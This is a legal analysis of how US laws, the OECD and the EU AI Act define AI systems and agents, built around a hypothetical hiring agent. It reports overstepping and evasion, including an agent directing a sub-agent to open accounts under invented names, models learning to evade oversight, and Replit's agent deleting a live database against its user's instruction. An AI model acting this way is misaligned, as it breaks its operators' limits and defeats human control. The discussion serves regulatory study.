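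Congress wanted a shared vocabulary for a huge department so that one senior official could coordinate its AI projects and Congress could fund them, and a broad definition suits that purpose. Dalton points out that the fourth item might cover basic statistical models, and that officials or contractors could label ordinary software as AI to win funding. The statute also doesn't specify how much oversight is "significant". Courts have hardly interpreted the definition, so these questions remain unresolved.

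### The OECD's two versions

The United States and dozens of other countries endorsed the OECD's definition in May 2019. The OECD published the revised text in November 2023.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | can "make" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
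| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| What it affects | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives matters most for agents. An objective is explicit if somebody states it, as when a company tells its agent to fill a job within three weeks, and implicit if the system acquires it another way, such as from patterns in its training data. Christine Custis, another contributor to the handbook, doubts that humans always define an agent's objectives. She cites Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which AI models help train other models under principles that people wrote. Principles are more general than objectives, so the people who wrote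 them may never have specified what the trained model ends up pursuing.

The OECD added "content" to its list of outputs because generated text and images fit awkwardly among predictions, recommendations and decisions. The hiring agent's text-to-speech program, for instance, produces audio without making a recommendation or decision.

"Adaptiveness after deployment" means that a system keeps changing once people use it, as when speech recognition software adjusts to its owner's accent. Under the revised text, adaptiveness varies between systems, so a model that never changes after release still qualifies as an AI system.

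The word "infers" seems to narrow the definition, but the boundary between applying a rule and drawing an inference from one is unclear. A script that rejects everyone without a forklift licence follows a rule and arguably infers nothing. However, the OECD's list of techniques that people usually call AI includes "knowledge-based approaches", which often reason from rules that human experts wrote.

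### Which wording lawmakers copied

Congress copied the OECD's 2019 text into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), but omitted the sentence on autonomy. It also added three functions: an AI system perceives environments, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to "formulate options for information or action". In his handbook entry, Nathan Walker praises Congress for dropping the 2018 comparisons with human thought but regrets that it did not mention generating anything. An agent that acts on its options still meets the definition, because it must formulate them before acting.

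This wording spread because other drafters could adopt it by reference. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, takes its definition from section 9401(3). A Michigan bill quoted in MultiState's *What Is AI?* repeats the phrase about human-defined objectives.

New York first copied the old wording and then replaced it. The RAISE Act, its law on the most powerful AI models, used "human-defined objectives" when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. That text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, had an effective date of March 19, 2026. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)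 Act*, uses California's wording almost exactly.

In 2024, California defined AI as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill on agentic AI, explains that the legislature took most of this definition from the OECD's 2023 text. The words "engineered or machine-based" came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The definition in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, including content, "for any explicit or implicit objective". It does not mention autonomy.

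| Text | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Human-defined | Not mentioned |
| New York, as signed in 2025 | Human-defined | Not mentioned |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Explicit or implicit | Varies |
| California | Explicit or implicit | Varies |
| Texas | Explicit or implicit | Not mentioned |

California's phrase about autonomy contains a small copying error. The OECD wrote that different systems vary in their levels of autonomy, but California requires a system that "varies in its level", which literally means that a single system's autonomy must change. The hiring agent meets this requirement because the company can choose among three approval settings. An agent sold with only one setting would not, which legislators surely did not intend. The more sensible reading is that any level of autonomy is enough. The phrase then excludes almost nothing, so Texas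 changed little by dropping it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system outside either state's definition.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The White House argued that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use.

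The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already defines as artificial intelligence, so the legal category did not change. It still includes, for example, a program that predicts which emails are spam. According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone amends them. An agency also could not use the new name to widen a statute, because after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what Congress meant by “artificial intelligence.”

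An agency might call a product it buys "Super Intelligence", but elsewhere the term usually means a system that surpasses human abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in Congress, uses a similar capability-based definition. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

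Use of the new name has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on one State Department page. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey, a lawyer, advises companies to expect two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some documents but not necessarily in all.

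The order may eventually matter more because it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and changes to existing references to AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates the deadline as November 28. If Congress takes this up, it could replace "human-defined objectives" in 9401(3), as the OECD and New York have done in their own definitions.

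### How much the label decides

Critics say that these definitions cover so much software that classifying something as AI determines very little. For example, an employer might fit a simple statistical model to its personnel records to predict which applicants will stay for a year. People did such calculations before they had computers, but the model takes inputs, produces predictions and influences who gets a job, so it probably meets every definition in the table above. MultiState warned early on that broad wording could cover algorithms that companies had used for years.

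The amended RAISE Act supports the critics' view, because it would cover almost the same companies if New York replaced "artificial intelligence model" with "computer program". Besides meeting the definition of an AI model, a covered model must have broad training data, be adaptable to many tasks, and have been trained using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

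Texas limits its law partly by defining a "consumer" as a resident acting in an individual or household context, which excludes anyone acting in an employment context. The hiring agent is plainly an AI system under Texas law, but someone who applies for the warehouse job is probably not a consumer and would then get no protection from rules that cover only consumers.

The California committee defends broad definitions of this kind as "umbrella" terms. It argues that legislators can narrow a broad term for a particular law, for example by defining a "covered AI system", more easily than they can widen a narrow one when technology changes. The committee also wants definitions simple enough for a business to apply without a technical study of how its software works. By July 2026, eighteen months after it took effect, California's definition appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes.

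That is a good argument as long as drafters remember to do the narrowing. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, uses the state's broad definition and adds no threshold of size or risk. The breadth does little harm in that law, because hardly anyone would claim that a spreadsheet had acted autonomously. But a law that required a yearly audit of all "AI" used in hiring might burden an employer whose only tool was the statistical model above.

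Legislators can also leave out the term "AI". When New York extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes, it added images "created or altered by digitization" and did not define AI.

One clear benefit of these broad definitions is that a company would struggle to argue that an agent able to rank 400 people and phone 40 of them is not AI. The only phrase that might support that argument is "human-defined objectives".

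### The hiring agent's assistant

Suppose that after two weeks the hiring agent has too few good candidates. It creates a search agent and gives it a goal that nobody at the company wrote, which is to find 50 people who live within ten miles and recently left warehouse jobs.

The wording in California, Texas and the amended New York law clearly covers the search agent, because the agent has an explicit objective and it doesn't matter who stated it. Section 238(g) also covers it, as a software agent that plans and acts. Whether 9401(3) covers it depends on whether the goal counts as human-defined.

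The company's original instruction may be enough to make the search agent's objective human-defined. People told the hiring agent to fill a job within three weeks for $3,000, and finding 50 candidates is a step towards that. Ordinary software also generates intermediate goals, as when a navigation program routes a driver through a junction the driver never mentioned. The statute's wording supports coverage too, because it includes a system that "can" work towards human-defined objectives, and a recruiter could have typed the same request into the search agent herself.

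The objection to this reading is that it gives "human-defined" almost no effect. Every machine's goals can eventually be traced to a person, and courts normally try to give each word of a statute some effect. The OECD also replaced the phrase, which suggests that it saw a difference. The objection is stronger when the new goal departs from the instruction. If a job site blocks the company, for example, the hiring agent might tell the search agent to open accounts under invented names. It would be odd to call that an objective the company defined, especially if the company had forbidden it.

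New York's original text defined AI in terms of human-defined objectives, yet its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". A model therefore still had to count as AI when it did something no user had asked for. This shows that drafters could use the phrase "human-defined objectives" without meaning to exclude independent behavior, though it is evidence about New York's legislature and not about Congress.

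The argument based on the word "can" is the most convincing, because a system's legal category should not depend on who assigned its current task. This reading makes "human-defined" nearly redundant, though, which is a good reason to delete the phrase.

The narrow reading would also have the strange result that the search agent is artificial intelligence only when someone supervises it. If the company requires approval of every action, a recruiter sees the search agent's goal and confirms it, so a human has at least adopted it. If she approves only the final offer, or nothing, no human knows that the goal exists, and the agent would fall outside the definition. Under the first item of section 238(g), by contrast, the absence of supervision helps to make a system AI.

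## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, proposed in April 2021, also used the phrase "human-defined objectives". The final Act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead, so the search agent that the hiring agent creates is an AI system in Europe no matter who set its goal. Nearly every AI agent meets this definition, whether or not a human approves its actions. Later terms in the Act are harder to apply, including those that determine whether a system is high-risk, when a change to it requires a new assessment, and how far people must be able to oversee it.

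### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The 2021 proposal covered software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions, if its developer had used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three entries: machine learning, approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, and a group made up of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. The proposal would have let the Commission amend the list as techniques changed.

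Developers know which techniques they used, so this test would have been easy to apply. But almost any analysis of data uses "statistical approaches", and a spreadsheet that averaged applicants' test scores might have counted as AI. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex and left statistics out of the definition to separate AI from simpler software. The European Parliament proposed wording close to the OECD's in June 2023, and the final text largely follows the definition the OECD published that November. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a move from a definition based on methods to a functional one.

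Under Recital 12 of the Act, the definition should match the work of international organizations, leave room for rapid technical change, and exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Nannini and colleagues add that a functional definition does not need updating each time engineers build AI in a new way. Agents are weak evidence for that advantage because they run on machine learning, so the old list of techniques would have covered them too.

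Parts of the list of techniques remain in documents that explain the definition. Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mention expert systems, search and optimization. A court can use these as examples but can also accept an unlisted technique.

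### The seven elements

The Commission adopted its guidelines on the definition in July 2025, almost six months after the definition began to apply. They are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They divide the definition into seven elements, some of which may be present only while developers build the system, and others only once people use it.

| Element | Meaning under the guidelines | The hiring agent |
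|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software; even quantum and biological computers count | Runs on a language model and ordinary software |
| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Chooses whom to reject before anyone approves it |
| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | Can learn during use, but need not | Qualifies even if its model never changes |
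| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that someone states, or that emerge from training or use | Has to fill a job in three weeks for $3,000 |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Learns from data or reasons from encoded knowledge | Uses a model that learned from text |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces any of these, or something similar | Ranks applicants, writes the advert, proposes a hire |
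| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Has an active effect on its surroundings, including digital ones | Phones people, sends emails and buys background checks |

Most of these elements exclude very few systems. Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that even a tax calculator or a rule-based spell checker runs on a machine, has objectives, produces outputs and can influence its surroundings.

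Two elements of the definition, objectives and outputs, fit the hiring agent slightly awkwardly. The guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes in the system, whereas the instruction to fill the job comes from a user. But implicit objectives include goals that arise from a system's interaction with its environment, so the instruction should fit one description or the other. Logging in to a job site is not obviously a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision, but the words "such as" leave that list open, and the agent has to decide to log in first.

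The agent is an AI system under all three of the company's approval settings. The setting changes only whether its output is called a recommendation or a decision. In the guidelines' recruitment example, a system's proposed candidate is a recommendation if humans will evaluate the proposal and a decision if the system applies it automatically. The agent's 360 rejections are therefore recommendations when a recruiter reviews each one and decisions in the other two settings.

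### Autonomy when a human approves every action

Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to work without human intervention. The guidelines exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to supply its input still qualifies if nobody has exactly specified the output.

When a recruiter confirms a rejection, she accepts a choice that the agent made. The agent therefore meets the definition's autonomy requirement even if the company requires approval of every action, and a vendor could not avoid the definition by building that approval step into the product. An ordinary email program would not meet the requirement, because the recruiter picks each applicant and writes each rejection herself.

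The minimum degree of independence is unclear. The guidelines require "some degree" of independence in one paragraph and "some reasonable degree" in another. Villalobos-Quesada asks whether any automatic processing is enough, and whether to assess the system as a whole or each operation separately. If any automatic processing is enough, it is hard to think of software that would fail the requirement. These questions matter for a medical calculator but make little difference for an agent that chooses its own next step.

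Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". They argue that an agent's autonomy comes from a change in structure, when a developer gives a model tools and runs it in a loop, and is not a "slider". On this view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in such a loop and can write to a live database.

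This describes agents well, but it does not show that the definition fails to cover them. Nannini and colleagues read the same phrase as covering every degree of human approval. Both accounts fit the hiring agent, which runs the same loop in all three settings with different amounts of human approval. The criticism would be stronger against a law that gave agents special duties, because its drafters would have to distinguish agents from chatbots, whereas Article 3(1) covers both as AI systems.

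### What "infers" excludes

The definition separates AI from other software mainly by requiring that a system infer how to generate its outputs. Under the guidelines' broad interpretation, inference includes deriving a model from data during development as well as producing an output during use. One of their examples is a language model that learns to predict the next token in a sentence, so the hiring agent easily meets the requirement. The forklift-licence script does not, because a person wrote its only rule.

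Many systems are harder to classify, and Meinel and colleagues argue that the word "infer" is too vague to settle whether they count as AI. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. They argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes, and that excluding it could encourage companies to choose designs that escape the Act.

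For example, an employer could train a model on ten years of personnel records, copy what it learned into a short table of points, and use the table to score applicants. The employer could argue that the scoring program is not an AI system because it only adds up points. The best reply is that Recital 12 excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a machine helped to define these. But the guidelines weaken that reply, because they exclude any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, without explaining how to measure performance. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, so a technique might stop counting as AI after it has been in use for long enough.

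Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a system that uses a patient's answers to a questionnaire to estimate the probability of a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions, and a computer used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate each answer's weight from patient data. The weights are now fixed, and a person could do the remaining arithmetic by hand. The system clearly inferred something during development, but in use it infers little or nothing. Villalobos-Quesada could not determine whether it is an AI system, because neither the Act nor the guidelines specify which phase counts for more.

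The European Commission accepts that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and recommends judging each system by its own characteristics. It also notes that most AI systems have no duties under the Act, so an unclear boundary often has no consequences. The boundary matters more to people who build simple tools for medicine or hiring, where the Act's duties can be heavy. Meinel and colleagues would give less weight to technical complexity and more to "limited controllability". An agent that selects its own criteria and tools would presumably meet that test, although regulators would need a way to measure control.

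### No separate category for agents

The European Commission says that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is an AI system because it also has an interface. One company may therefore have duties for the model while another has duties for the agent.

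Some of these duties already apply. Since August 2, 2026, an agent's provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The hiring agent must therefore tell the 40 applicants it phones that it is an AI system. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply to agents, whatever their level of risk.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and may develop further strategies. Its view that the definition covers agents is convincing, but the definition alone imposes few duties. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the rest of the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, built and used by companies with distinct roles.

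### The first references to the Court of Justice

The first two AI Act cases before the CJEU both come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, which did not directly ask in either case what an AI system is.

In Case C-806/24, which the Sofia court referred in November 2024, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer who did not pay his bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86(1) of the AI Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems.

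The Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. The Sofia court asks whether the customer may know which algorithm calculated his invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses such a system. Many of the other questions are about consumer law, including how much a phone company may charge when a contract ends early.

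The CJEU could answer all the questions without interpreting the definition of an AI system. Phone billing is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so Article 86 would probably not apply even if the billing software were an AI system. Software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not meet the definition anyway, because people wrote the rules it follows.

Case C-245/25 is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert used software to help write a report for the court. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether such a program is high-risk under point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems meant to help a judicial authority interpret facts and law.

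EU Law Radar's commentary *Case C-245/25, DZI* treats the software as actuarial. It notes that an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the answer is no. But it suggests that the CJEU could reason as it did in *SCHUFA* and consider how strongly the judges rely on the software's output, in which case an expert's signature on the report would prove little.

This case could bring the CJEU closer to addressing the definition, because the Sofia court describes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and seems to treat either as enough. The CJEU might reply that automation alone does not make a program AI. But it could also decide the point on the ground that the expert is not a judicial authority, or decline to answer because the relevant rules do not apply yet. The Sofia court itself asks whether it may refer questions about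 such rules.

Smith concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither case can succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both have problems beyond timing. The CJEU had decided neither case by then, and EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending.

### How intended purpose makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose falls within an area listed in Annex III, such as education, credit or employment. Point 4 of the annex covers recruitment, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk however its provider describes the technology. An agent with the same design would not be high-risk if its intended purpose were to summarize meeting notes.

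Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Ranking 400 applicants by how well they would do a job is profiling, so a company should not be able to claim the exemption for such a system by requiring approval of every action.

An AI system's intended purpose depends largely on what its provider says about it. These statements include the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales material, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A vendor that advertises its agent as a recruiter will struggle to deny that purpose later, just as Tesla could not rely on the small print about supervision when California examined its advertising.

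This approach suits a product with one function, but a general agent can both book travel and rank job applicants, even if its provider never mentioned recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing other uses, or whether authorities may consider what customers do with the agent.

Osmond and Jego argue that the Act's "foundational flaw" is its reliance on a static intended purpose and the concept of foreseeable misuse, because a developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. But the Act requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, not to predict every step. For example, a provider can foresee that some employers will use an office agent to screen job applicants, even if it does not know which job sites the agent will visit.

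Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarize, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. On that reading, many general office agents would be high-risk by default. Nannini and colleagues advise providers either to block high-risk uses both technically and contractually, or to design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply.

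Responsibility can also pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. If the warehouse company buys a general agent whose provider has effectively excluded recruitment, and uses it to rank applicants anyway, the company takes on the provider's duties. These include a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

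Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, after the 2026 amendments, the original provider has to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The warehouse company might therefore have to assess an agent it knows little about without the original provider's help.

Osmond and Jego argue that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a company builds its own agent by running someone else's model in a loop and connecting it to a live database. But under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use, under its own name, is the system's provider. Determining what that company can learn about the underlying model is a separate and harder problem.

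Classification was difficult even for simpler systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act was still a draft at the time. Agents add new unclear cases. For example, an agent that trains a company's own staff may or may not count as part of a vocational training institution.

### When an agent changes after its assessment

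A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider.

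Much of what agents do is not a modification. Nannini and colleagues give the examples of choosing tools from a documented list and using information from earlier in the same session, if the provider tested and documented this behavior. The hiring agent can therefore move from one listed job site to another without this counting as a modification. But learning that changes the model's weights may well be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it, for example if the agent retrains every month on recruiters' corrections.

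The same test applies to new tools. If the company connects the agent to a service that searches applicants' social media accounts, and the provider assessed the agent without that service, the change is unplanned. It may also affect compliance, because the agent now ranks people using data that nobody has checked for bias. Connecting the agent to a new calendar program probably wouldn't affect compliance.

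The test is harder to apply when an agent changes without anyone updating it or adding a tool. An agent may build up a memory across many tasks, combine its permitted tools in unexpected ways, or find ways around oversight. For example, the hiring agent might record that recruiters tend to approve people who live nearby, and give distance slightly more weight with each vacancy. After a year its rankings could be quite different, although nobody had changed anything and the shift had not happened on any single day.

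EU product law does not handle this kind of drift well. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software change is a substantial modification if it alters the product's function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Someone must also make the modified product available or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues observe that this test suits separate updates, whereas an agent may change continuously without a new release. They call this mismatch the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

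They conclude that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behavior drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. The provider then does not know whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, so it cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. To comply, it would need to regularly save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare the agent's behavior with the original assessment, and reassess the agent once the difference passed a set limit.

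The reasoning is persuasive because it follows from the provider's ordinary duty to show that its product complies. It also affects fewer agents than it may seem to, since a provider could clear the hiring agent's memory after each vacancy. The proposed remedy is less certain, because a provider may not know where to set the limit. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems.

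They also wrote in April 2026 that this was already the legal position, but the amendments adopted that summer postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues cite late technical standards as a key reason for the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent.

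### Human oversight under Article 14

Under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, enough human involvement can take a decision outside the law. Under the AI Act, a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk category, and the possibility of human oversight is one of the things the category requires. Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

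- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Nannini and colleagues explain that, under Article 14, the provider's risk assessment determines whether people should review actions beforehand, as they happen or afterwards. The article does not require anyone to approve every action. Later review is not enough if an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to someone's rights. The hiring agent cannot take back a rejection email, so its provider has good reason to let a recruiter stop the email before it goes out.

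Nannini and colleagues also warn against relying on instructions to the model, because a model trained with rewards may learn to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it. They would put the controls in the surrounding software, so that the agent cannot send a rejection until someone approves it. To avoid constant delays, the software could pause only the steps that depend on the approval, so the agent could keep arranging interviews while the rejections wait.

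Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful about controlling agents in this way. Automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist if the agent has already rejected half the applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act places few clear duties on the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor the agent and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these duties require complex oversight measures. Their doubt is reasonable for measures such as a team of reviewers or a new monitoring system, but less so for simple ones. For example, if the instructions tell the company to keep an approval screen switched on, switching it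 off breaches the duty to follow them.

A human reviewer can also take the blame for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who calls such a person a "liability sponge". A recruiter who has to confirm 360 rejections in an hour could easily be in that position.

### The hiring agent under the Act

The hiring agent is an AI system in all three approval settings, and it is high-risk in all three because the company uses it for recruitment. From December 2027, however, the setting will affect how the provider can comply with Article 14.

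If the company requires approval of every action, the provider has to give the recruiter enough information to judge each rejection and make it likely that she will notice errors. If it requires approval of only the final offer, she needs a way to review the 360 rejections and reverse them, preferably before the emails go out. If it requires no approval, someone still has to monitor the agent and be able to stop it. The provider might decide this setting is too risky for recruitment and remove it.

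Changing the setting is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed all three settings. But suppose the provider assessed only approval of every action, and a manager at the company installs a program that clicks "approve" automatically. The provider did not plan for this, and the program defeats the oversight the assessment relied on. The company could argue that it changed how it uses the agent, not the agent itself. If that argument failed, the company would become the provider of a high-risk AI system and would have to assess it again.

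## California's attempt to define agentic AI

In June 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, proposed a separate legal category for agents, which the European Commission sees no need for. His bill, SB 1106, would have added a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" to state law for later statutes to use. It went through two versions in a month and failed in August.

SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the bill would have given brokers less time to meet their duties under the state's Delete Act. The Senate passed that version 39–0 on May 19, as FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records. Cabaldon replaced the text on June 11, so the Senate never voted on a definition of agents.

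The new bill would have imposed few requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, explains that the Office of Emergency Services would have had to cover agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. The bill would also have added the term to the definitions in a law on training data, without changing that law's duties. Cabaldon argued that AI tools vary widely in what they can do, and that legislators who could not tell them apart might regulate some too heavily and others too lightly.

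### The June text

The June version defined agentic AI as "stochastic artificial intelligence" that is capable of all three of the following:

1. Working towards "multistep or abstract objectives" by breaking them into tasks or delegating them. This "may include" changing its behavior based on outcomes instead of the user's instructions or consent.
2. Acting, for example by running code externally, using external tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts.
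3. "Egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or its user.

A stochastic system involves chance, as when a language model picks its next word partly at random. A shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system, and network egress means sending data out of a network. The third condition therefore required that an agent be able to act outside the environment where it ran. The definition excluded any system that could respond only to direct prompts and had neither network egress nor shell access.

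The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, said it would support the bill if the legislature changed the definition. It objected to the word "stochastic", which describes today's language models but not every agent. A regulator would have to establish how stochastic a system was before enforcing the law. The Center also objected that a system had to meet all three conditions, so one that carried out tasks by itself would fall outside the definition if it could not leave its network. Finally, it thought details such as network egress and purchases were too narrow or would soon become outdated.

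The first objection is right. Some agents follow deterministic rules, and a language model that selects words without randomness can spend money just as easily. It is debatable whether such a model is still stochastic, since it calculates a probability for each possible word.

An incident in the committee's analysis supports the second objection. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though its user had told it not to change anything without approval. An agent that could access only that database and couldn't send anything outside the network could have done the same damage.

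The June text's definition was also circular, because it counted what a system could do "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". If one program only plans and another only acts, neither meets all three conditions alone, so neither qualifies as "other agentic artificial intelligence" whose abilities could count towards its partner's. A team of specialized programs might therefore fall outside the definition even though together they meet all three conditions.

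### Two alternatives

The Center proposed its own definition, which required at least one of planning, delegating and acting through tools. But it applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would have excluded any single agent, however capable.

Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the June definition was "neither simple nor broad". They wanted it to be both, as with California's general definition of AI, which other statutes quickly copied. They argued that a durable definition describes "what a system does, rather than how it does it". Their sample definition covered AI systems made up of "one or more agents" that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" divide up work, respond to changing circumstances, and choose or carry out actions in pursuit of complex goals.

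The sample avoids most of the June text's problems. It doesn't specify a type of model, it covers single agents, and "semi-autonomously" allows for human approval. But it doesn't define "agents", and it may cover a navigation app that divides a journey into stages and reroutes the driver when an outside service reports a traffic jam. The analysts would probably accept this breadth, since they expected later laws to narrow the term.

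### The July replacement

The committee instead adopted new wording from Cabaldon, which defined agentic AI as a system that can work towards an abstract or multistep goal by independently dividing it up or delegating parts of it. The system adjusts its behavior in response to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and it must be able to "act in the world". The new definition dropped the word "stochastic" and the condition about leaving the network. Running code, making purchases and logging in to accounts were now examples of acting.

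This answered much of the Center's criticism but created a new problem. Under the June text, an agent's planning "may include" acting on outcomes without the user's consent. The July text dropped "may include", so acting without consent reads as a requirement. The change added a condition about human oversight to a definition based on capability, perhaps unintentionally, since the committee's analysis does not discuss it.

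A company might also argue that "adjusting its own behavior" means learning. Osmond and Jego criticize New South Wales government guidance for describing agents as adapting "continuously through learning", because the model inside a typical agent does not change during use. If the July text required learning, it would exclude most agents, so the better reading is that changing a plan during a task is enough.

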